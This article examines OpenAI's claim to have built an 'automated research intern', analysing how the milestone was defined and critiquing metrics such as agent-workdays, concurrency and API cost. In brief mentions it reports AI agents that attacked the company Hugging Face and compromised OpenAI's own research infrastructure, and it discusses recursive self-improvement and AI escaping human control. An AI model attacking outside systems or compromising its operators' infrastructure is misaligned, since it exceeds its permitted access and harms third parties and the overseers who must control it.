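# OpenAI's September 2026 claim to have an automated research intern, and how to judge it

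## What OpenAI promised in 2025 and what it announced in September 2026

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced that it had an "automated research intern". It used the phrase for an AI system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI had set this goal in October 2025, with a deadline of September 2026. By March 2028 it also wants an automated AI researcher, a system that delivers bigger research projects with much less human direction. Both systems are meant for research on AI itself, so the claim bears on how fast AI will improve and how much of that improvement people will still steer.

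### Agents, tokens and the work of an AI researcher

The systems behind the claim are coding agents, which are language models that can write code on a computer, run it and read the results. OpenAI's is called Codex. Suppose a researcher reports that a training run crashed and asks for the cause. The model writes a command to open the log file, and the software around the model executes the command and returns the contents. The model finds the error message, edits the code that produced it, runs a short test and checks the result. This cycle repeats until the test passes, the agent stops or the researcher steps in. One researcher can run several agents at once, and an agent can start subagents to do parts of its task.

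The model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which is a short word or a piece of a longer one. Outside developers pay for OpenAI's models by the token. A job with many cycles uses many tokens, so the token count is a convenient measure of how heavily a company uses its agents. But it measures only the amount of text, and an agent that spends the afternoon on a wrong idea can use as many tokens as one that fixes the bug.

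Researchers mostly run experiments. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the field in *An Alien Mind* (2026) as largely an experimental science, in which even the biggest training runs are experiments and sometimes surprise the people who launch them. Nobody can work out on paper whether a new training method will help, so somebody has to try it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the September post that carried the announcement, lays out the steps. Researchers design an improvement and write evaluations, which test how well a model performs. They build the software to try the improvement at scale, and they watch the training for bugs and unsafe behaviour. If the idea succeeds, they merge it into a core training run. A failure at any step can hold up all the others.

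Coming up with an idea may take only a small part of a researcher's week. A researcher might suspect that a different mix of training text would make a model better at mathematics. To test this, they have to change the code that loads the data, start training runs at several sizes, find out why one of them went wrong, and decide whether a small gain is real or noise. Much of this work suits an agent because it is easy to specify and fairly easy to check. Deciding whether the idea is worth the computing power is much harder to hand over.

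AI laboratories have wanted to hand the whole research process over to AI for some time. The Information, a technology news site, called AI that can do research to improve itself the "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI. OpenAI steers its research toward this goal because Pachocki believes it is the only way to stay at the frontier. The company also says that automated research could lower the cost of advanced AI, and that an automated AI researcher could also do safety research.

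Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, underlies all these reasons. In RSI, AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors, which then do the same. If each generation shortens the wait for the next, progress could keep accelerating. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that some people think RSI could produce a breakthrough in alignment, the problem of making AI systems follow human intentions and values. Many safety experts, however, fear that other abilities would improve faster than alignment, and that the result could be an "intelligence explosion" in which AI escapes human control. A research intern that works under human direction is well short of RSI, since it adds labour while people still choose the questions.

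### The livestream of 28 October 2025

OpenAI set its two target dates on the day it completed its change to a public benefit corporation, according to *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025). Chief executive Sam Altman hosted a livestream that day, in which he and Pachocki explained the new structure and shared some of the company's internal research goals, with what Altman called an unusual level of transparency.

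The transcript *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (2025) shows how Pachocki arrived at the dates. He said a good way to judge progress is by how long a person would need for the tasks that models can do. He put the figure at about five hours at the time and pointed to models that matched the best people in contests such as the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming competition. He expected the figure to keep rising quickly, partly through better algorithms and partly because models could spend far more computation thinking about a single problem. He said it should be acceptable to use entire data centres for a scientific breakthrough.

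Pachocki said OpenAI was planning to have, by September 2026, "quite capable AI research interns that can meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by using a significant amount of computing power. The goal for March 2028 was "a system capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects", which he also called a fully automated AI researcher. Altman described the two goals more loosely as "an intern-level AI research assistant" and "a legitimate AI researcher", and said they were the core thrust of OpenAI's research programme. His version of the 2026 goal was slightly different because it required only a level of skill, whereas Pachocki's interns had to speed up OpenAI's researchers.

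OpenAI presented the dates as a working plan that might fail, but did not estimate the chance of failure. Pachocki said the company might be quite wrong about the particular dates. Altman called the September goal "plausible" and added, "We have set goals and missed them miserably before." MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* quotes his recap on X, where he wrote, "We may totally fail at this goal", but said the potential impacts were so large that he thought the public should know about it. He also said the systems would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the processors that train and run AI models.

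OpenAI's stated mission concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), and a viewer asked when it would happen. Pachocki answered that people would probably look back on these years as the transition, with no single moment dividing before from after. Altman said the term had become "hugely overloaded". He thought it more useful to set a goal of a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, "and define what that means", than to look for a definition of AGI that would satisfy everyone. That is a fair argument for dated goals, including the research intern, and it makes their usefulness depend on how OpenAI defines them.

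### A separate forecast about discoveries

OpenAI made a second set of predictions that autumn, which is easy to confuse with the first. On the livestream, Altman said that models might begin to make small discoveries in 2026 and "medium or maybe even larger" ones by 2028. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), published nine days later on 6 November, repeats the forecast a little more cautiously. It describes the 2026 discoveries as "very small" and places the more significant ones "in 2028 and beyond". OpenAI was "pretty confident" about the later discoveries but said it could be wrong.

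These forecasts cover the same years as the research goals, but they are about discoveries. An agent could implement a researcher's experiment perfectly without discovering anything, and finding a new mathematical proof doesn't mean a model would be much help in a laboratory that trains models. OpenAI has treated the two as competing for effort. In September 2026 Pachocki wrote that the company could improve its models at mathematics research with more focus, but had not made this a priority because RSI and automated alignment research seemed more urgent.

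Pachocki had spoken of tasks of about five hours, but the November statement gave a different figure. It said that AI had gone, in software engineering, from tasks that take a person a few seconds to tasks that take "more than an hour", and that OpenAI expected systems able to do tasks of days or weeks "soon". The two figures are compatible, because Pachocki's referred to a programming contest and the November one to everyday software work. The length of task an AI "can do" therefore depends on which tasks someone picks. OpenAI's later definition of a research intern, with its tasks of "a few days", relies on this kind of measure.

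OpenAI wrote that its systems seemed "more like 80% of the way to an AI researcher than 20%". It did not explain how it arrived at those percentages, and they are best read as a statement of confidence. In the same document, OpenAI raised the possibility that the whole field should slow down to study AI systems more carefully as they approached recursive self-improvement.

### The announcement of 6 September 2026

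By the summer of 2026, Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, had told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6, then the company's latest announced model, over a human research intern for most tasks. This was one employee's preference, stated at a conference where OpenAI was recruiting, and "most tasks" doesn't specify which ones.

OpenAI made the formal claim on the Sunday of the Labor Day weekend, three days after the release of GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* reports that, the day before the claim, OpenAI had acknowledged another incident of misbehaviour by its agents.

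OpenAI's post makes the claim in one sentence, which begins "According to our measurements". The company was assessing its own models, used by its own staff, against a goal it had set itself. Most of the post describes how OpenAI's researchers use coding agents, with figures such as 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running time for every day of human work.

OpenAI said it published because highly capable AI should be under democratic control, which requires an informed public debate. It argued that the public therefore needs to know how AI is speeding up research inside the leading laboratories, as well as about particular risks and incidents. It hoped to encourage other companies to disclose similar data and to help the field agree on measurement methods. It also wrote that the law should require companies, including itself, to publicly track their progress towards RSI, and that it would keep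 reporting without such a law, as far as security and trade secrets allowed.

Staff repeated the request in public. In the discussion of *Research acceleration* on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, the team warned in one message that by default only people inside a few laboratories would see recursive self-improvement (RSI) happen. A researcher who had joined OpenAI a week earlier asked readers which of the published graphs had done more harm than good, so at least one person there thought that publishing them might do harm. One reader called the post's opening sentence an obvious "applause light", meaning words that invite approval without conveying much, and doubted that the post had a natural audience. The software developer Simon Willison, in a link post on *Research acceleration* (2026), joked that it was "RSI day at OpenAI" and pointed out that the company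 had not spelled out the abbreviation, which is a real failing in a document meant to inform the public.

OpenAI cautioned that its measurements were preliminary and that it counted as a "researcher" any member of its research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. More importantly, it did not expect research as a whole to speed up by as much as the individual figures, because work that agents cannot do takes up a growing share of people's time and because computing power is limited. It concluded only that the data fit the impression of many of its staff that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress".

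OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. This fits the definition of an intern as something that works under direction, and it shows how far OpenAI still is from the 2028 goal.

OpenAI was blunter about full RSI. It admitted that it did not yet know how to get there safely with systems that stay aligned, and that it could not assume safety work would keep pace, since more capable systems can be harder to monitor. It promised to slow down or stop if it found a risk unacceptable, citing its pause in some training after its own agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. It also wrote that the reasons for building automated researchers do not mean that rapid RSI is "necessarily an outcome we should pursue".

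In an essay published the same day, Pachocki writes that he expects the current speed of progress can be sustained into recursive self-improvement. He also writes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Yet the strongest argument he sees for training much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other AI. Kahn calls this circular because it answers dangerous AI with more powerful AI. Pachocki partly addresses this by separating what one company must do to stay at the frontier from what the research community should do together. He says his reasons for the first do not show that a great acceleration is right for the second. But if every laboratory reasons this way, none will slow down first, which is presumably why he also asks for mandatory safety standards and international coordination.

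OpenAI published a second set of measurements on 18 November 2026, in another *Research acceleration* post (2026) with the subtitle *The jagged frontier*.

### Timeline

- **28 October 2025:** Altman and Pachocki announce the goals of a research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028.
- **6 November 2025:** OpenAI forecasts "very small discoveries" by AI in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028.
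- **About July 2026:** Noam Brown says he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks.
- **20 July 2026:** OpenAI temporarily shuts down a service it uses for training, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.
- **3 September 2026:** OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra.
- **6 September 2026:** OpenAI announces that it has reached the research intern goal, and Pachocki publishes *An Alien Mind*.
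- **18 November 2026:** OpenAI publishes its second set of measurements.
- **March 2028:** OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.

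## Deciding what counts as a research intern

OpenAI's one-sentence definition of a research intern covers "well-defined research tasks" that the system does "under human direction". These include jobs that would keep a skilled researcher busy for "a few days". The definition has no pass mark, so anyone who wants to check the claim has to decide what each phrase requires. On some readings OpenAI had its intern by the spring of 2026, and on others it missed the deadline.

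Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that the definition is qualified to cover well-defined tasks, steered by a human, that last days rather than months. That is fair, but "a few days" is also the most demanding part of the definition, because without it an agent that corrected a typo in a settings file might qualify.

### "Well-defined research tasks"

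A task is well defined if the person assigning it has decided what to do and how to tell whether it worked. "Find out whether this filter on the training text raises the mathematics score" is well defined, but "Make the model better at mathematics" isn't, because the agent would first have to choose an approach. Pachocki made a similar distinction in an April 2026 interview on the podcast Unsupervised Learning, *OpenAI’s Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026). He thought OpenAI was close to systems that could carry out a specific technical idea, such as a different way to run an evaluation, but he did not expect to be able to tell a system to "go solve alignment" that year.

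The definition leaves open how much work a person must do to specify the task. A researcher who spends a day writing instructions for a three-day task saves two days at most, and may have done the hardest thinking already. It is also unclear which tasks count as research. OpenAI counts people who build infrastructure as researchers, so repairing the software that launches experiments may qualify too. Doug Downey of the Allen Institute for AI, who has no connection to OpenAI, was impressed by how much coding people can now delegate. But in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026), he left open whether the same would work in science more broadly.

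The best evidence on this clause would be a random sample of the instructions OpenAI's researchers typed, along with the time they spent writing them.

### "Under human direction"

A person directing the agent has to at least choose its task, but how much they do after that can vary. Directing could mean giving an instruction on Monday and reading the report on Thursday, or it could mean checking in every half hour to correct the agent's course, which leaves the researcher little time for anything else.

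OpenAI reported that, over the previous six months, a human had stepped in at least once to correct or redirect the agent in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Counting these interventions doesn't measure how much the human contributed. An intervention could be a ten-second instruction that any human intern might need, such as "Use the newer dataset." It could also be an afternoon spent finding a bug that the agent missed, in which case the researcher has done the difficult part of the task. To judge this clause, an outsider would need to know how many minutes of human attention each finished task took and who solved the hard parts.

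The word "system" also leaves room for interpretation. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes the intern as a "parallel execution layer around human researchers", in which people decide what needs doing and several agents take on limited pieces of it. If a researcher splits a three-day project into a dozen short jobs, the agents may finish the whole project even though no one gave them a three-day task.

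### "Including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days"

"A few days" presumably means working days, or between 16 and 40 hours. The time is measured for a skilled researcher, which makes this clause harder to meet than the name "intern" suggests, since a student new to the laboratory could need two weeks for the same job. The figure refers only to the human's time, and the agent may need forty minutes or a week.

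A job that takes three days on the calendar may contain only five hours of work, because a training run can take all night and the researcher does other things in the meantime. The definition doesn't specify whether calendar time or working time counts. In its own measurements, OpenAI sorts tasks by an estimate of how long a human would take. A stronger test would be to time several skilled researchers on a set of tasks before giving the same tasks to an agent.

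Longer tasks also tend to be less well defined. Pachocki said on the podcast that even when the criterion for solving a year-long mathematics problem is perfectly clear, what to do on the first day is "a pretty open-ended problem". A three-day task has some of the same difficulty, because it usually involves decisions that nobody foresaw when writing the instructions.

"Including" is the loosest word in the definition. It requires only that the system can do some tasks of a few days, and leaves open what share of them it can do and how reliably. Finishing one three-day task correctly would meet this requirement. Someone relying on an intern would want to know whether it finishes closer to 10% or 90% of such tasks correctly.

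### One three-day task, read three ways

Suppose a researcher wants to follow up a colleague's old experiment, in which removing low-quality web pages from a small model's training text raised its score on a mathematics test by two points. The task is to reproduce that result and then test three variants: a stricter filter, a looser filter, and the original filter with the remaining pages repeated.

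A skilled researcher might need three working days. On the first they find the old settings, get the code running on current software and start two training runs, one with the filter and one without. The next morning they see a gain of half a point instead of two. They spend most of the second day finding out why, and discover that somebody has since changed how the test marks answers. On the third day they correct the scores, run the variants and write up the results.

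Most of this is routine. The half-point gain is the hard part, and the three readings differ mainly in who has to deal with it.

| Reading | What the researcher does | What the agent does | How often it must work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Writes one paragraph of instructions and reads the final report | Notices that the gain is too small, finds the change in marking, corrects it, and repeats the runs to separate real differences from noise | On about nine in ten comparable tasks |
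| Middling | Also spends ten minutes on the failed reproduction and suggests checking the marking | Reports that the reproduction failed, follows the suggestion and completes the rest correctly | On more than half of comparable tasks |
| Lenient | Splits the job into parts, checks each one and finds the marking problem | Makes the changes it is told to make, runs the variants and tabulates the scores | At least once |

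An agent that overlooked the half-point gain and ranked the variants on faulty scores should fail on all three readings, even if its report looks just as complete.

The strict reading is probably too strict as a test of usefulness. Let *T* be the hours the researcher would need alone, and *h* the hours they spend instructing, steering and checking the agent. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, and the researcher does the job by hand when it fails, the average saving is *pT* − *h*. When *T* is 24 hours (three working days) and *h* is 3, an agent that succeeds half the time saves an average of 9 hours per task, and one that succeeds more than one time in eight still saves some time. If *h* rises to 12, the agent has to succeed more than half the time to save any. So an unreliable agent can be well worth using, provided it needs little attention and the researcher can spot its failures.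 Spotting them matters because a wrong result that people believe can waste far more than three days.

### Whether the bar moved

OpenAI's wording changed between the promise and the announcement. On the 2025 livestream, Pachocki promised interns that would speed up OpenAI's researchers, but he didn't say how long their tasks would be. News sites reported different goals from the livestream. The Information reported a prediction of AI that could do research at the level of an intern. The Decoder, a site that covers AI, reported a system meant to speed up human scientific research significantly, which is broader than what Pachocki said.

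The length of task came later, in March 2026, when Pachocki told MIT Technology Review that an intern would be a system you can "delegate tasks [to] that would take a person a few days". The September wording changed "a person" to "a skilled researcher", which raises the standard, because a skilled person gets more done in a few days. It also changed "delegate" to "under human direction", which lowers the standard, because delegating a task suggests leaving the system to work on its own. The word "including" lowers it further, because few-day tasks defined an intern in March but were one kind of task among others by September.

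The biggest change is that the definition no longer requires acceleration. A system that did every task correctly but took as much human time as it saved would meet the 2026 definition but not the 2025 one. OpenAI's September post mentioned acceleration, but not as a requirement for the intern. On balance, the definition became more specific and somewhat easier to meet. Pachocki had already spent six months describing the goal in terms of days of work, so the change doesn't look like a last-minute attempt to rescue the claim.

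His remarks that spring suggest that he expected more than an occasional success. According to The Decoder's report of the March interview, AI was doing experiments in a weekend that had once taken him a week of coding. On the lenient reading, that alone would have met the goal half a year early. Yet on the podcast in April he spoke of the intern as something still to come, and said that OpenAI had the pieces and mostly needed to put them together.

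### How OpenAI staff described the milestone

Noam Brown used a different test in July, when he said he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. A reporter from The Information had asked him, at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, whether OpenAI was making progress towards an automated intern. Brown compared the model with a person, whereas OpenAI's definition specifies a length of task. He might prefer the model because it is faster or cheaper, even if its work is no better. And if most of an intern's tasks are short, he could prefer it for "most tasks" without trusting it with a three-day project.

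The article's headline went further, calling the model better at AI research "Than Most Human Interns". This applies "most" to interns rather than tasks. A model could be the better choice for four tasks in five and still be worse than every human intern at the fifth, which might be the one that matters.

Altman made the least guarded version of the claim in his keynote on 29 September at DevDay, OpenAI's conference for developers (Constantin, 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*). He told an audience of 2,500 that the company had predicted a year earlier that it would reach the goal within 12 months, and that it had now done so. He left out the written claim's qualifiers, including "according to our measurements". DevDay was a product event, and he also launched a cheaper model and a $500 subscription plan there.

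Tejal Patwardhan, a research lead at OpenAI, followed him on stage with a more useful statement. She said the company's models now completed more than a third of day-long research tasks with no human help. That rate of unassisted success falls well short of the strict reading, even though the tasks are shorter than those in the definition. So does the 46% for tasks of two to four hours that *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports from OpenAI's November data. Neither figure rules out the middling reading, which allows some human help.

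We can't assume Patwardhan's figure applies to three-day tasks. If a three-day task consisted of three day-long tasks, each with an independent one-in-three chance of success, the agent would finish only about one in 27 without help. The true rate could be much higher, because agents can repair their mistakes and some projects are easy from start to finish, but OpenAI would have to measure it directly.

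### Where the intern ends and the automated AI researcher begins

The podcast host asked Pachocki how he would know that OpenAI had reached intern-level capability, and what workflow he would look at. Without naming a workflow, Pachocki said that an intern differs from a fully automated researcher in how long people would let it "work mostly autonomously", or in how specific its task has to be.

The definition includes the second part of this criterion, as "well-defined", but not the first. It measures how long a person would take, whereas Pachocki's criterion measures how long the system works alone. One agent might finish a job in an hour that would take a person three days, while another might run unattended for two days on something a person could do in a morning. In The Transcript Desk's edited transcript of the same conversation, Pachocki says he doesn't think OpenAI is very far from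 models that can work autonomously for a couple of days, and he expects people to give them vaguer instructions and less supervision over time.

For now, he says, people who want to build something larger with an intern still have to supervise it and keep an overall vision of which pieces fit together. The 2028 system is supposed to take over much of that. In MIT Technology Review, Heaven describes Pachocki's vision of "a whole research lab in a data center", with systems that can work indefinitely and coherently, as people do.

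In the filtering example, the intern receives the filter and the three variants. An automated AI researcher might receive only the goal of making the model better at mathematics. It would have to decide that the training text was worth examining, think of the filter, and drop the idea if the first results were poor.

In its September post, OpenAI describes even this system as an automated AI researcher "that can work under human supervision". Supervision is looser than direction, because a supervisor watches the work and can stop it but doesn't choose each task. Pachocki also expects "a pretty continual evolution" from today's Codex, so there may be no clear point when an intern becomes a researcher. Unless OpenAI says beforehand how large a project the 2028 system must deliver, and with how little help, people will have the same argument about that deadline.

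### What a human intern does besides finishing tasks

OpenAI's definition covers only part of what a human intern does. Over a summer, an intern learns which datasets are unreliable, which old results nobody trusts and whom to ask about the training software, so they need much less explanation in August than they did in June. A language model can learn from the instructions and examples it is given, but it loses what it learned when the session ends unless something saves it. Pachocki called continual learning, in which a model would keep learning as it is used, "the thing that we're building". OpenAI's definition doesn't require continual learning, so an agent that needed the same explanation every morning could still qualify.

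Interns also come up with questions. Given the filtering task, a good intern might ask whether the original two-point gain was real, or whether the filter was removing useful pages along with the bad ones. OpenAI's definition leaves the questions to the person giving directions. But Pachocki said on the podcast that he now watches for whether a model can discover new things and carry out longer research problems. He also said that GPT-5.2 Pro, an earlier model, had already contributed some minor but "quite impactful" ideas, though these were very small compared with what he expected later.

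Laboratories take on interns partly to find and train future researchers. At the conference in Seoul, young researchers with doctorates queued at OpenAI's booth to talk to its staff and recruiters, and The Information's reporter expected human internships at the company to be scarce. An agent may well do this summer's tasks more cheaply, but it depends on people who can define a task properly and recognise a wrong result, and people learn to do this partly by doing such tasks themselves.

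## Measuring how much the agents work

OpenAI defines a research intern by what an agent can do, but a widely repeated number from its September post measures how long agents run. OpenAI wrote that, as of mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using "3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labor". An agent-workday is eight hours of running time by one agent, regardless of what the agent achieves.

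To get the ratio, take the total hours *A* that agents ran in some period, divide by eight to turn them into workdays, and divide again by the number of human workdays *W* in the same period:

ratio = (*A* ÷ 8) ÷ *W*

Suppose 100 people each work one eight-hour day. At a ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, their agents run for 310 agent-workdays, or 2,480 hours. That is 24.8 agent hours per person, about the same as each person running one agent day and night. But three agents per person running only during office hours would total nearly as much, so the ratio alone doesn't show whether people leave agents working overnight or run several at once during the day.

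### What counts as running

Adding up agent hours requires a rule for what counts as running time, and OpenAI's September post doesn't give one. A team working for OpenAI, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), had published such a rule in June in *The Shift to Agentic AI*. They measured "turns", each of which is one request from a user and everything the agent does in response. They counted gaps of up to 30 minutes between an agent's responses as running time, but dropped longer gaps because the agent was often paused or waiting for its user. They counted overlapping turns in full, so one person's total could exceed 24 hours in a day. They excluded turns that no one was following interactively, such as those a script launches in bulk.

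Under this rule, waiting can count as work. Suppose an agent spends five minutes editing code, starts a test that takes 25 minutes, and then spends two minutes reading the result. The rule counts all 32 minutes, though the agent was idle for 25 of them. If the test had taken 40 minutes, the rule would have dropped the wait and counted only seven minutes. An agent that checks on a training run every 20 minutes through a ten-hour night is credited with more than a full agent-workday, while one that does the same job by waiting until the run ends is credited with almost nothing.

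OpenAI may have used a different rule for the September ratio. But how waiting is counted would matter under any rule, because OpenAI listed monitoring runs among the kinds of agent work that had grown notably since January.

### Heavy users and typical ones

The average of 24.8 hours may describe very few people. Johnston and colleagues found that on 11 June, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex that day had it running for 2.5 hours, while those at the 99th percentile had it running for about 71 hours, equivalent to roughly three agents around the clock. These figures cover the whole company, including its lawyers and recruiters, so they can't be compared directly with the research organisation's ratio. But use is also uneven among researchers. In August, the researcher at the 90th percentile used roughly twelve times as much as the median researcher, measured by cost.

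A few heavy users can therefore raise the ratio a lot. If ten of the 100 people in the example each ran 160 agent hours a day, they would account for 1,600 of the 2,480 hours. The other 90 would average just under ten hours each, which is still a lot of agent time but less than half the average for all 100.

### The rise since June

Before June 2026, agents in the research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 times as many, so the ratio of agent hours to human hours more than tripled in about eleven weeks. That implies a doubling time of less than seven weeks. No company hires that fast, so nearly all of the rise must have come from agents running longer or in greater numbers.

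The growth probably wasn't confined to the heaviest users. Johnston and colleagues found that daily agent running time rose by nearly 88% between early April and 11 June for employees at the 99th percentile, and by an even larger percentage for those lower down the distribution. These figures also cover the whole company, and they end before most of the rise that OpenAI reported in September.

Passing 1 would be a milestone for the research only if an agent hour were worth a human hour, and nobody has shown that it is.

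### Running several agents at once

OpenAI also measured this change by concurrency. Its September post charts a growing number of researchers who run four or more agents at once. The chart uses each person's peak for the day and counts subagents as well as the agents the person launched. eWeek treats the 3.1 ratio as including subagents too. OpenAI stated this only for the concurrency figures, although it would be odd to leave subagents out of a total for the whole organisation.

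By the November update, more than two thirds of researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). One unusually high day can raise this average. A researcher whose peaks over five days were 2, 3, 9, 4 and 2 averages four, but reached four on only two of the days. The peaks may also be short, because in the June paper, turns counted as simultaneous once they had overlapped for 30 seconds.

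The count also includes subagents. If a researcher gives an agent one instruction and the agent splits the job among three subagents while continuing to run, the count reaches four, even though the researcher has made one request and may have only one result to check. So the two-thirds figure doesn't mean that most of OpenAI's researchers spend their days supervising four separate projects.

The June paper found that 28.6% of users at OpenAI ran five or more agents at once at some point in the week before 11 June. That figure is a poor baseline for measuring growth because it covers all employees, uses a higher threshold, and takes the highest point of the week instead of an average of daily peaks. The paper is more useful for comparing OpenAI's users with outsiders. Only 10.7% of OpenAI's users never ran more than one agent at a time that week, against 67.4% of users with business accounts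 elsewhere and 63.9% of those with personal accounts.

Part of the reason may be that the workplace Johnston and colleagues describe doesn't limit how much AI anyone uses. A researcher there loses little by starting a fourth agent, even if it is unlikely to help. Heavy use shows that people find agents worth trying, but it would be stronger evidence of the agents' value if each researcher had to pay for the hours from a fixed budget.

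### Why 3.1 agent-workdays are not three days of research

Fortune (2026) quoted the ratio among "striking details" of how AI is helping to accelerate OpenAI's research. The ratio measures how long agents run, so it doesn't mean that they produce three days of research output for every day a person works. OpenAI's wording makes it easy to misread, since "workday" and "effort" normally describe human labour. Mink, in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, was more careful and wrote of workdays "of runtime".

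Turning running time into output takes two more numbers. Let *u* be the share of agent hours that end in work the researchers keep, and let *e* be the number of human hours that each of those agent hours replaces. Then the agents' output, in human workdays per human workday, is

3.1 × *u* × *e*

The popular reading assumes that *u* × *e* equals 1. If researchers keep half of the work and each useful agent hour replaces half a human hour, the output is about 0.8 days. If each useful hour instead replaces four human hours, the output is 6.2 days. OpenAI has published neither *u* nor *e*, so the agents' output could be well below or well above three days.

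The value of *e* can vary widely from task to task. An agent that takes an hour to do a job that would take a person three days adds an eighth of an agent-workday to the total, while one that spends 48 hours on a job a person could do in a morning adds six. A faster model could even lower the ratio while leaving the researchers better off, because it would finish the same jobs in fewer hours.

As for *u*, Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, imagines four agents that run for a combined 25 hours or so while a researcher works an eight-hour day. The running time would be the same whether they delivered five useful experiment implementations, delivered three useful ones and two dead ends, or spent much of the time retrying things that failed.

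Duplication also lowers *u*, and it is sometimes deliberate. A researcher with a stubborn bug might set four agents on it for two hours each and keep the best fix. That uses an agent-workday for one fix and discards three quarters of the work. This may still be sensible, because the researcher gets a better fix without spending any longer on it. But someone who reads the ratio as output would count all four attempts.

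The research institute Epoch AI used a different approach that comes closer to measuring the value of the agents' time. It studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex and had language models estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributor-days contained work that would have taken more than 24 hours unassisted, up from 2% a year earlier. No engineer could do that much alone in a day, so AI very probably made a large difference on those days.

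This measure counts only accepted work, so a dead end adds nothing to it. The estimates come from language models, and Epoch AI treats them as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. Longer changes also aren't necessarily more valuable, and the contributors were writing a software product rather than running experiments. Despite these weaknesses, the measure provides a useful contrast with agent running time. A day with more than 24 hours' worth of accepted work was still unusual for these engineers in the spring, whereas by August the *average* member of OpenAI's research organisation had agents running for more than 24 hours a day.

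OpenAI seems to accept the distinction. Its November post lists agent usage under "Inputs" and lines of code, experiments and a measure of model capability under "Outputs". Its commercial writing is less careful. *The work now within reach*, a September essay by OpenAI's finance chief, repeats the 3.1 figure under the heading "More work becomes worth doing", shortly after explaining that customers spend more as they find more value. The ratio alone can't support that argument, because failed jobs add to it just as successful ones do.

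### Whose hours the ratio includes

OpenAI's broad use of "researcher" affects both the agent hours and the human workdays in the ratio. People who manage projects could lower the average, because they add workdays but may run few agents. If 20 of the 100 people in the example ran none, the other 80 would average 31 agent hours a day instead of 24.8. People who build infrastructure could raise it, since much of their work is coding and repair that suits agents. Without a breakdown by job, readers can't tell whether someone who designs and runs experiments has more or less agent time than the average.

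The records are also incomplete. OpenAI says that its metrics cover "most, but not all" use of coding agents, because the tools its researchers rely on change so quickly. By itself, this gap makes the ratio of 3.1 too low. If the logs captured 80% of the running time, the true ratio would be about 3.9. The trend is harder to correct, because coverage may have changed over time. If OpenAI had connected a popular tool to its logs in July, the ratio would have jumped without anyone working differently. If researchers had moved to a tool outside the logs, the ratio would have understated the rise.

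The human hours are also somewhat uncertain. OpenAI used a standard eight-hour day, but it didn't explain whether it counted a workday for each person on the payroll or estimated the hours people actually worked. If its researchers typically worked ten hours and the company counted eight, the ratio of agent to human labour would be about 2.5 to 1, a fifth lower than it appears.

### The November update

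In its November data, OpenAI reported an average running time of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, which The Rundown AI describes as an elevenfold increase. That is 45.6 hours, equivalent to nearly two agents running continuously for each researcher.

The Rundown AI gives no starting date for the elevenfold rise, so the growth rate is uncertain. Dividing 5.7 by eleven gives a starting level of about 0.5 agent-workdays, or four hours a day. That is consistent with a ratio below 1 before June, but it could match any of several months. The success rates in the same update cover March to October. If the running time covers the same period, it doubled about every two months. If the comparison starts in January, like several in the September post, it doubled about every two and a half months.

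It is also unclear whether the September figure of 3.1 and the November figure of 5.7 measure the same thing. The September figure is the total for the whole organisation divided by workdays of human labour. The November figure is an average per researcher per day, and "day" could mean a working day or any day of the week. Agents can run at weekends, so if the average covers all seven days, each researcher's agents do 39.9 agent-workdays a week, or about 8 for each of the five days a person works. The average might also leave out researchers who ran no agents on a given day. If they made up a tenth of the staff, including them would lower the average from 5.7 to about 5.1.

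The agents' running time very probably rose between August and October on any of these readings, but the pace depends on which is right. If the two figures are directly comparable and the November figure describes October, running time grew by 84% in about two months. At that rate it was doubling roughly every ten weeks, more slowly than over the summer. If the comparable figure is 8, running time was still doubling in less than seven weeks and hadn't slowed.

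## Putting a price on the agents' work

OpenAI also put a dollar value on its agent use. Counting hours gives equal weight to an hour spent waiting for a test to finish, which costs almost nothing, and an hour of reasoning by a large model, which can cost a lot. Dollar values reflect that difference. OpenAI wrote that by mid-August 2026, the median researcher was using more than $600 of agent work a day at API prices, the public per-token rates for outside developers. At the 90th percentile, the figure was more than $7,000.

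Half of the other researchers use agents more than the median researcher, and half use them less. Only a tenth use them more than the researcher at the 90th percentile, so $7,000 is where the heaviest tenth begins, and some people use far more.

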